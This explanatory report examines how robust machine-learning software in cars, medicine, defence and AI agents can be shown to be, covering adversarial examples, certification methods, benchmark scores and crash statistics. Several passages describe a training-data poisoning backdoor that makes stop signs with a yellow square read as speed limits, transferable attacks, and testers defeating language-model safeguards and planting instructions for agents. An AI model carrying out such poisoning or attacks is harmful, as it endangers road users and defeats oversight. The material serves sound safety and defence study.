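# Robustness of Machine-Learning Software in Safety- and Security-Critical Uses as a Problem of International Cooperation

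## What is robustness, and why is it harder to assure in machine-learning software?

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working correctly when its inputs or surroundings change, whether by chance or because of an attack. Engineers have long required it of autopilots, brakes and reactor controls. It has become harder to demonstrate because some of the software in such machines now comes from machine learning, in which a training procedure derives the program's behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer.

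Regulators have closely examined a failure that happened on an Arizona highway in November 2023. Johna Story, 71, had left her vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun glare, and a Tesla Model Y hit her at high speed, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. The car was using Full Self-Driving (FSD), driver-assistance software that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. FSD relies on cameras alone, and neural networks trained on driving footage interpret the images.

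The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in 2024 and in March 2026 raised it to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of inquiry that is not yet a finding of defect. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD has a component that is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer make out the road and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update to this component might have affected three of the nine crashes.

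Driving is a safety-critical use, one in which failure can injure or kill people or cause grave damage. A use is security-critical if an adversary gains by making the system fail, as in defence, policing or network protection. Many uses are both. NHTSA is looking for assurance, which is evidence and argument, open to outside checking, that a system is safe or secure enough for a stated use.

How much robustness is enough varies greatly by use. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee report from the US National Academies, the country's main science-advisory body, counts a system as safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates for that use. At the 2022 accident rate, a person could board a commercial jet every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Road crashes in the United States, by contrast, killed 40,901 people in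 2023.

Robustness is a narrower property than safety and can be defined mathematically for a single model. A model f is robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, where d measures how far apart two inputs are and ε is a small distance. Certified robustness is a proof of this property within a stated range.

To use the formula, an engineer must first decide what the model should be robust against, because fog, a tilted sign and rain on the lens each call for a different d. Every useful model also has a boundary between its possible answers, and inputs close to that boundary always fail the test. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, makes both points and borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls on a gas tank make a burst less likely but more violent, while a relief valve prevents the explosion even if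 the walls are thin. Making a model more robust is like thickening the walls, in that it makes failure less likely but does not keep the system safe when the model fails.

### Three sources of failure

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. A racing drone trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial, error and reward, beat the Swiss champion by half a second. The National Academies committee recounts that human champions easily outflew it after a small change to the track. The problem is less visible in medicine. Because training minimizes average error, it sacrifices accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. A scan-reading model from a university hospital may therefore do badly on military veterans or rural patients, among whom those rare cases are common.

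A system can also meet unfamiliar situations within its declared operating conditions, which are the roads, weather, patients or missions for which its maker says it is fit. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the robotaxi company Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Whether training data or hand-written code caused those faults, city streets will keep producing situations that nobody listed in advance.

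An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. In a well-known demonstration, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a school bus led the image classifier AlexNet to label it an ostrich, though the two pictures look identical to a human. Such small changes work because a picture contains so many numbers. Suppose a model's score for "bus" were a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who shifts every value by a tiny amount ε, each in the harmful direction, moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum can be large, since even a small colour image has some 150,000 values. Altering physical objects can also fool a model. After researchers put a few stickers on a stop sign, a model classified it as a speed-limit sign.

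Faulty training data builds errors into a system before it runs. People label training pictures by drawing a box round each object and naming it, and they leave boxes out, misplace them or choose the wrong name. The data can also contain a misleading pattern. The National Academies committee notes that one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Deliberately corrupting the training data is called poisoning. An attacker who can add pictures to the training set might include stop signs that carry a small yellow square, all labelled "speed limit". The finished model would read ordinary stop signs correctly and pass ordinary tests, but it would misread a real stop sign if somebody stuck a yellow square on it.

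### How engineers assure conventional critical software

Before machine learning, engineers had developed a demanding process for building safety-critical software. IEC 61508, which dates from about 1998, is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, and DO-178C governs software in aircraft (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, 2021). Engineers first list the hazards and estimate how likely and how serious each one is. They then write safety requirements, design and code the software to meet them, and test the result at each level against the requirements for that level. The more serious the consequences of a failure, the stricter the demands. IEC 61508 grades them from level 1, which might suit a traffic light, to level 4, for something like an airliner's electronic flight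 controls.

A train door, for example, may be required to open only if the train is stationary, the platform is on that side and the driver has pressed the release. A programmer writes this as one decision with three conditions. For its most critical software, DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and four tests are enough here. In the first, all three conditions hold and the door opens. In each of the others, a different condition fails and the door stays shut. An inspector can trace the requirement to its line of code and then to its tests, or start from any line and trace it back to the requirement it implements.

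None of this guarantees that the rules are good. In early 2024, two cars in Ford's hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary vehicles at night, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), from the US transport accident investigators, gives the Ford drivers' impairment or distraction as the probable cause of both crashes. One driver was distracted, and the other was drunk and probably on the phone. In San Antonio, the system's failure to detect the stationary car contributed. But the investigators could also point to a specific design choice, which was that Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because Ford worried that it would mistake signs and overpasses for cars and brake unnecessarily. Outsiders can find a rule like that, dispute it and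 press Ford to change it, but they have no comparable rule to look up when a neural network fails to detect a car in glare.

### Which steps break when software learns

Writing the requirement is the first step to fail, because nobody can state in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. The training examples serve as the specification instead. The National Academies committee says this specification is always incomplete, since no one can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Engineers have to assume that an input between two known examples will get an answer between theirs, but some learning algorithms do not behave that smoothly.

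It is also hard to trace a requirement to the part of a trained network that meets it. The network's behavior depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters, and no identifiable group of them implements "stop for a person in low sun". Tests like those for the train door don't help much either, because a single picture passed through the network runs nearly every line of its code. A tester can cover all the code and learn almost nothing about how the network will handle the next picture. Covering the possible inputs is also difficult, because images vary in so many ways that each is far from every other, and it is hard even to say which region a training set covers. Mathematical proof is available only for narrow classes of change to the input and does not scale to large networks, so assurance depends mostly on testing.

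A natural response is to restrict the system to conditions it can handle, as safety engineers routinely do. This requires a monitor that detects when the system has left those conditions, and in a car the monitor often depends on machine learning too. Tesla's visibility monitor had this job. The committee describes a paradox in training such a monitor. It needs unfamiliar examples to learn to recognise the unfamiliar, but once engineers have collected those examples, they would usually rather train the main model on them. The developers must therefore assume that the surprises they thought of resemble the ones to come, and they cannot check this before deployment.

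Repairs are also difficult to verify. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that the regulator was questioning whether a 2025 software recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported events came after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place. That count suggests the fix may not have worked but does not prove it, because it does not account for how far the cars drove before and after that date.

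Much of the older safety routine still applies. Engineers can list hazards, keep testers separate from builders, and set out their evidence as a structured argument, known as a safety case. The National Academies committee would add a catalogue of driving or working scenarios, with an accuracy target for each, and models with accurate confidence levels, so that predictions given at 99 per cent confidence are correct 99 times in 100. These measures do not yet amount to certification. Tambon and colleagues found in 2021 that no method existed for certifying machine-learning software. Four years later the committee wrote that many safety standards still did not directly consider machine learning, that some prohibited certain applications of it, and that standards bodies were only beginning to codify ways of handling its risks.

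### A few per cent against one in a billion

On ImageNet, a test in which software names the object in a photograph, researchers regard an error rate of 5 per cent as excellent. The committee contrasts this with the methods for conventional critical software, which aim for failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The first figure is fifty million times the second, and the committee considers the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

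The comparison is loose. The committee gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹, which aviation engineers normally count per hour of flight, while ImageNet error rates are per picture. A car's camera takes many pictures a second, and one misread frame seldom causes a crash. In Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, committee member Thomas Dietterich draws a more revealing distinction between machine-learning researchers, who have generally looked at average accuracy, and safety engineers, who worry about the worst case. Suppose one picture in a thousand shows low sun and a model fails on every such picture. Its average accuracy drops by no more than a tenth of a percentage point, but a commuter who drives west every evening encounters the failure daily.

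In principle, engineers could build a reliable system out of unreliable detectors, as they do with unreliable parts elsewhere. If each detector missed one object in twenty, independently of the others, seven of them together would miss fewer than one in a billion (0.05⁷ is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰). But independence is hard to achieve, because glare blinds every camera that faces the sun at once, and models trained on similar data are likely to share the same gaps. Mixing kinds of sensor helps, and the committee gives radar and lidar (laser ranging) alongside cameras as an example. Tesla, by contrast, began to drop radar in 2021. Radar would not necessarily have prevented any of the nine crashes, since the Fords had radar as well as a camera and did not brake either.

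### Where the problem arises, and why it crosses borders

The best public record comes from cars, but the same difficulty arises wherever machine-learning software does critical work. Aircraft developers are applying it to avionics and drones. In medicine, models analyse scans, and in robot-assisted surgery they identify organs and track instruments. Armed forces want it for uncrewed vehicles and for recognising targets, where an enemy has strong reason to supply misleading inputs. Network defenders use it to detect intrusions by attackers who change their methods in response to what it catches. AI agents are systems built on a language model that plan steps, use tools and carry out tasks. Attackers can also plant instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read.

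Few of these systems are built and used within one country. Developers commonly adapt a large model, pre-trained on data from across the internet, to many separate tasks, so a weakness in the original can reappear in products from unconnected companies. Parts and data also come from outside suppliers, and even BlueCruise depends on road maps from another company. Tesla has sought approval for versions of FSD around the world, but the evidence needed to judge the software may not be available in every country where it is used. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two US collisions involving Teslas that were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had blacked out the reasons in the US reports, and the Dutch approval file was also sealed, so anyone in a third country who wants to judge the same software can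 see neither.

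## How much robustness can be demonstrated today?

Most published robustness figures concern local robustness. As defined earlier, a model is locally robust at an input x if its answer stays the same for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. A sign reader can be robust at one photograph of a stop sign but not at another photograph of the same sign. Researchers grade a whole model by its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures for which it gives the right answer throughout the permitted range. Its clean accuracy is the share it gets right when the pictures are unaltered.

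Tests usually measure the distance in one of two ways. Many limit how much any single colour value can change. The main ImageNet test, for example, lets each value move by up to four steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Other tests use straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so many small changes can count as much as one large one.

Even if each colour value can change by at most four steps up or down, there are far too many permitted pictures to check one by one. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each with nine possible settings, so the number of permitted pictures has more than 143,000 digits. A tester can therefore either search for one that makes the model fail or prove mathematically that none exists.

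### Searching for a failure

A tester who has the model's parameters can calculate, for each colour value in a picture, whether raising or lowering it would push the model towards a mistake. The simplest attack, described earlier, shifts every value at once by the full permitted amount. A stronger version takes many small steps, recalculating the directions after each one and bringing the picture back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

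Measured robustness can differ greatly between single-step and multi-step attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran both kinds on 1,000 pictures against ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with a limit of 16 steps. The single-step attack succeeded on 49.2 per cent of the pictures and the ten-step attack on 99.6 per cent. A tester who ran only the single-step attack would have believed the model robust on about half the pictures, when it was robust on almost none.

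An attack can disprove a claim of robustness but never prove one, because a stronger attack might succeed where it failed. Researchers have often tested their own defences with attacks that were too weak. When other researchers ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, on published defences, nearly all were less robust than the original papers had reported. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, now scores every model with AutoAttack.

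### Proving that no failure exists

Certification tries to prove that a network is robust, but most methods that analyse the network's internal calculations do not scale to large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most scalable certification method available.

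The procedure starts by making many copies of a picture and adding random noise to every colour value in each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The model classifies every noisy copy, and the most common answer wins. Let pA be the probability of the winning answer and pB that of the runner-up. Then no change to the picture can alter the winner if its straight-line length is less than

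R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the model answers "stop sign" on 90 per cent of the noisy copies and "speed limit" on the other 10 per cent. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

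The proof works because an attacker who alters the picture also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and after a small shift the new cloud still overlaps most of the old one. In the worst case for the defender, all the pictures the network labels "speed limit" lie beyond a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. Even then, "stop sign" still gets 75 per cent of the votes after a shift of 0.3, and its share falls to half only at 0.64. No other arrangement of the answers is worse, so the guarantee holds whatever the network's internal structure.

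Nobody knows pA exactly, so the tester runs the network on a finite number of noisy copies and calculates a lower limit for pA that holds with, say, 99.9 per cent confidence. If 100 copies all give the same answer, that limit is only 93.3 per cent and the radius is 0.75. If 100,000 copies do, the radius is about 1.9. Testers therefore commonly use between 10,000 and 100,000 copies for each picture. At that rate, testing every picture from a car camera that takes 30 a second would require at least 300,000 runs of the network every second.

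Seferis and colleagues calculate that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number of copies is enough, with little loss in the guarantee. They also extend the method to models that take a picture and a text and write a reply. A second model sorts the replies into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless, or into a robot's possible commands, and the smoothing procedure counts the replies in each class. The guarantee covers changes to the picture but not to the text.

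### What the guarantee leaves out

The certified radius of 0.64, measured with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, applies to the picture as a whole. Spread evenly over 150,528 colour values, it lets each one change by less than half of one step out of 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, which is already outside the guarantee. An attacker who changes every colour value by the full four steps allowed in the ImageNet test moves the picture by about 6.1, nearly ten times the certified radius.

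Weather changes a picture far more than that. A thin fog that brightens every colour value by a tenth moves the picture by about 39, or sixty times the radius. A 16-by-16-pixel sticker that changes each value it covers by half moves it by about 14. Distance is the wrong measure for a new road layout, because a picture of an unfamiliar junction is a new input, and a certificate issued for another picture does not apply to it. This is the distribution shift described earlier, and no choice of r deals with it. Any standard that prescribes a robustness test has to specify the kind of change as well as its size.

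The guarantee also covers only the stability of the answer, not its correctness. If the model classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign on 90 per cent of the noisy copies, the procedure certifies that wrong answer with the same radius of 0.64.

Engineers also cannot simply add more noise to widen the radius. In the formula, R grows in proportion to σ, but heavier noise hides the object, which lowers pA and causes more mistakes. Noise with σ at 0.5 is already heavy, since it typically shifts each colour value by a large part of its full range.

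In response, researchers have developed separate guarantees for separate kinds of change. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) deals with stickers, which it calls patches. It builds on an older method that blacks out one region of the picture at a time, using a set of masks chosen so that any sticker of a stated size lies wholly under at least one of them. If the model gives the right answer under every pair of masks, software can recover that answer from any copy of the picture that carries one such sticker. The older methods could give this guarantee for a clean picture but not for one that already had an adversarial sticker on it, which is the case that matters once a system is in use.

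MRCert can do so. It reached 35.1 per cent on ImageNet, by a measure that Zhou and colleagues call adversarial certified accuracy, for stickers 16 pixels wide, which cover about half a per cent of a picture 224 pixels wide. PatchCURE, a leading earlier method, failed completely on the same measure. MRCert assumes a single square sticker and issues no certificate if it detects more than one, whereas the researchers who fooled a model into misreading a stop sign used several.

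### How well vision models score

Attack-based tests give the broadest view of current performance. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 entries on RobustBench with models that had no special defence. Nearly all robust models get their robustness from adversarial training, in which developers attack the model with altered pictures during training and teach it the right answers. The table gives the most robust model on each of three tests. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 consist of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, while ImageNet has larger pictures in 1,000 categories.

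| Test | Largest change per colour value | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps of 255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps of 255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps of 255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, an attacker can make the most robust listed model fail on 38 per cent of pictures with changes that a person would hardly notice. The true figure may be higher, since an attack stronger than AutoAttack might succeed on more pictures.

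Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The same model gets 21 per cent of them wrong, against 9 per cent for the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models were still on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. Even if an ordinary model with 91 per cent clean accuracy failed on every attacked picture, the robust model would make fewer mistakes overall only if attackers altered more than about one picture in six. The ordinary model could therefore be a reasonable choice for a carmaker who expects few attacks, but not for an army that expects an enemy to choose when it fails.

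These scores may understate what is now possible. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, and the benchmark's test images have not changed for years. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6 per cent among those published in 2019 to 77.4 per cent among those from 2024, so the trade-off between accuracy and robustness was still easing when new entries stopped.

Changes not designed to cause harm do less damage than deliberate attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that random perturbations succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time on average across 36 vision models. Failure rates ranged from 1.9 per cent for the best model to 21.4 per cent for the worst. Even the lowest rate is far above what engineers accept in conventional critical software.

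Buyers cannot infer robustness from accuracy on ordinary inputs either. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two openly available models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy under attack.

A robust model may still categorize images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four classifiers in pairs, with robust accuracies between 42.2 and 62.3 per cent. A search program adjusted the inputs to an image generator until the two models confidently disagreed, with one classifying the image as a lion, for example, and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, on 1,008 such images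 in all. Each model matched the participants' choices about half the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them about 86 per cent of the time.

The experiment's design nearly guaranteed the models' score. The two models always disagreed and participants had to side with one of them, so the scores had to average about 50 per cent. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images. These models agreed with participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. This gap means that high robust accuracy does not show that a model draws the line between two categories where a person would.

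### Traffic signs on real roads

All these tests feed altered pictures straight into a model. A car adds a moving camera and much other software, and a sticker on a sign has to work despite both. For years, researchers mostly attacked traffic-sign recognition in academic models. The first large-scale measurement of physical attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems appeared in 2025 at NDSS, a computer-security conference.

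The team tried published attacks that either hide a real sign or make the system detect a false one. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain commercial systems, but they did not carry over to other systems. Overall success rates were much lower than the academic results had suggested.

The researchers traced part of the difference to a common design feature they call spatial memorization. Once the system has recognised a sign at a particular place, it keeps it in memory there even if it fails to detect the sign in later camera frames. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must therefore succeed in every frame as the car approaches. An attack that worked on 90 per cent of frames, with each frame independent of the others, would hide the sign through 30 frames in a row only about 4 per cent of the time.

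The same memory could help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that is not there. If a single reading were enough to store a sign, a fake that fooled the model in only one frame in ten would succeed within 30 frames about 96 per cent of the time. Real systems may require more than one reading, and neighbouring frames resemble each other, so both figures are only illustrations. They show why a model's robust accuracy is a poor guide to the robustness of the car around it. The surrounding software can make the car safer than its model against one attack and more vulnerable to another, and a tester needs the finished car to find out which.

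### Language models

Limiting attacks to a small distance r makes little sense for a language model, because an attacker can usually type anything. Developers instead train the model to refuse harmful requests and add filters around it, and testers try to get past these safeguards. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind defeated most of twelve published defences.

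More than 100 contributors from 13 countries were slightly more hopeful in the consensus they drew up after meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They found that developers had made the safeguards of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, much harder to break. But they agreed that both human experts and attack programs can still consistently get round these safeguards. One competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems in public use.

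The two findings are compatible. Making attacks harder improves security because it stops casual attackers and gives defenders time to notice persistent ones. But the difficulty of an attack is weak evidence for assurance, because the effort needed may fall as soon as someone publishes a better attack, and a hostile state can put in far more effort than a hobbyist. The Singapore group also judged that current methods cannot give strong quantitative guarantees about how frontier systems will behave. The evidence on AI agents, which several governments have begun to test together, therefore consists mainly of the attacks testers tried and the results.

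### Weaknesses that carry over

An attacker often does not need access to the system they want to fool, because an adversarial example made on one model will often fool another, a property known as transferability. The attacker builds the altered picture on a substitute model whose parameters are all available, then presents it to the target.

Wang and colleagues made altered pictures on ResNet-50 and tested them on seven other ordinary image classifiers. The basic ten-step attack fooled ResNet-50 almost every time but the others in only 7.5 to 36.5 per cent of cases, because it was fitted too closely to one model. Attacks designed to transfer did much better, and one of them, GRA, fooled the other seven in 46.3 to 84.6 per cent of cases. Each colour value could change by up to 16 steps, four times the limit in the ImageNet test, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

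Closed commercial products are exposed too. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes recent attacks in which researchers prepared pictures using several openly available image encoders at once. An encoder is the part of a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers for the rest of the system to use. When the researchers asked commercial models such as GPT-4o to caption these pictures, the models gave the description the researchers had chosen more than 90 per cent of the time.

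A weakness found in one product may therefore be present in many others, including products from companies that share no code. Transferability is also another obstacle to combining unreliable detectors into a reliable system, since one altered picture may defeat most of them at once. How far a weakness spreads varies. GRA's success rate was nearly twice as high on its easiest target as on its hardest, and the sign attacks that worked perfectly on some commercial systems failed on others. The maker of the first product can confirm the flaw there, but someone has to test the other products to learn whether they share it.

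Defenders might also benefit from shared parts. Xia and colleagues propose certifying a shared encoder instead of each finished product. Their method averages the encoder's output over many noisy copies of a picture, and they prove a lower limit on how similar this output must remain when an attacker makes a small change to the picture. Suitable products built on the encoder could then derive their own guarantees from that result. The proof covers only changes that are small in straight-line (Euclidean) distance, so robustness to fog or new road layouts would need other evidence.

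## Why can one company not gather enough evidence alone?

When nobody can prove that a system will keep working, the main evidence is its operating record. Engineers run the system for a long time, count its failures and calculate how high the true failure rate could still be. The calculation is simple, but it often requires more operating time than one company can accumulate before it releases a product.

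### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial might be a mile of driving or an hour of flight, and no trial affects the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has watched n clean trials wants to rule out that the system was bad and merely lucky. The tester therefore chooses a small number a, the acceptable risk of being fooled, and requires

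(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/a) / (−ln(1 − p)). For small p, −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly p, so n must be at least about ln(1/a)/p. At 95 per cent confidence, a is 0.05 and ln(1/a) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. A system with a true failure rate of p or worse would pass that many trials in a row at most one time in twenty.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the US research organisation RAND, applied this formula to driverless cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

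Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed for more demanding claims and for more common kinds of harm. They used a 95 per cent confidence level for all the figures.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
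| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent takes so long because the tester has to observe about 96 deaths. Safer cars are harder to measure because they produce fewer deaths to count. The human benchmark also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

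### One failure in a billion hours

The aviation target mentioned earlier is fewer than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/p rule, showing that a system meets it requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a single copy of the system about 342,000 years.

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), with an even stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

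They also considered a shortcut in which testers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment by other researchers, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

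In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely and then sees T hours of operation without a failure, the observer should give the system a T/(T + t) chance of surviving another t hours. After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another thousand is therefore only 50%. For better than even odds of surviving a billion hours, the observer must already have seen more than a billion hours without a failure.

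### What one company has managed

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving project had 55 cars and had covered 1.3 million miles in about six years. The project became Waymo, which publishes safety data for five US metropolitan areas. According to that data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, up from about 220.6 million three months earlier. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in early July.

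That does not mean Waymo has passed Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires that nobody die. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and publishes no separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant finding. The miles also come from many versions of the software and only from surface streets, whereas the figure of 1.09 covers every kind of American road.

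The record is strong for less severe harm. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Its rates imply about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and three serious ones where they would have had 58. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger who could be injured. But crashes in which an airbag inflated, which do not depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo, were also 82 per cent rarer, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference.

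The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reviews the written accounts of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. Companies must report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. For 22 per cent, the answer was yes or maybe. Carrier Management (2026) gives 64 such crashes for driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive reported for human drivers. The judgements are subjective and the mileage still came from Waymo, but the result, like the company's own analysis, favours the driverless cars. In IIHS's *Waymo's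 driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

Waymo has shown, largely with its own data, that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers do on the streets of a few mostly warm cities. It might eventually show the same for deaths. The 11 billion miles in the table assume an improvement of only 20 per cent, and a larger improvement would take far fewer miles to detect. Two or fewer deaths in 580 million miles would establish that Waymo's death rate was below the human average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If its true rate were 80 per cent below that average, it would have about an 87 per cent chance of achieving that record. At its spring 2026 pace of about 200 million miles a year, Waymo would reach that distance around the start of 2028.

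However, that evidence would arrive years after the cars began carrying the public, and a company with a tenth of Waymo's fleet would take ten times as long to collect it. The evidence would also fall far short of the aviation target of one in a billion, which requires 3 billion hours. At 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours, less than half a per cent of that requirement.

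### When fleets can pool their records

Under Kalra and Paddock's assumptions, one company with 100 cars would take 12.5 years to drive the required 275 million miles. Ten such companies together would take 15 months, because each would drive only a tenth of the distance.

The combined record is evidence about each fleet only if the fleets are alike. Suppose each of the ten has driven 27.5 million miles without a death. Together they have shown that their average death rate is below the human one. But if nine of the fleets never killed anyone and the tenth killed people at ten times the human rate, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that all ten had clean records. Unless a regulator has some reason to think that the fleets share a failure rate, it can judge the tenth only on that fleet's own 27.5 million miles. Pooling therefore requires comparable software running under comparable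 conditions.

A software update violates the first requirement. If Waymo updated its software every month and restarted the mileage count each time, it would log about 17 million miles per version at its spring pace. That would show only that the death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate. Waymo instead combines all its releases because splitting them would reduce statistical power, and it notes that researchers have long grouped several manufacturers' emergency-braking systems in the same way. Combining releases is a sound way to measure a technology's average past performance, but it provides weaker evidence about the latest release, which may contain a fault that no earlier version had. Developers cannot solve the problem by freezing the software because, as the National Academies committee points out, they have to retrain it as it meets new kinds of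 objects.

Driving conditions differ between countries, and results vary even within the United States. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, though the sample was small. A regulator who relied on the Phoenix record would have expected about twice the reduction that San Francisco got.

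Requiring purely local evidence also takes a lot of driving. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. By the 3/p rule, the cars need about 14 million miles there without such a crash before the Atlanta record is sufficient evidence on its own. None of the five areas has much snow, and Waymo now plans to open in Munich and in London and Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The company is also moving its software to a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5.

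A shared supplier causes a different problem. If ten companies buy the same vision model or the same maps, their fleets become easier to compare, but they may also fail at the same time. Suppose a map supplier sends out a dangerously wrong update about once every ten years. Ten fleets that drive for the same year gather ten fleet-years of experience with potholes and pedestrians, but only one year of experience with the supplier. They will probably see no bad update, so their combined record will understate the risk. To estimate it correctly, whoever pools the records has to know which parts the fleets share.

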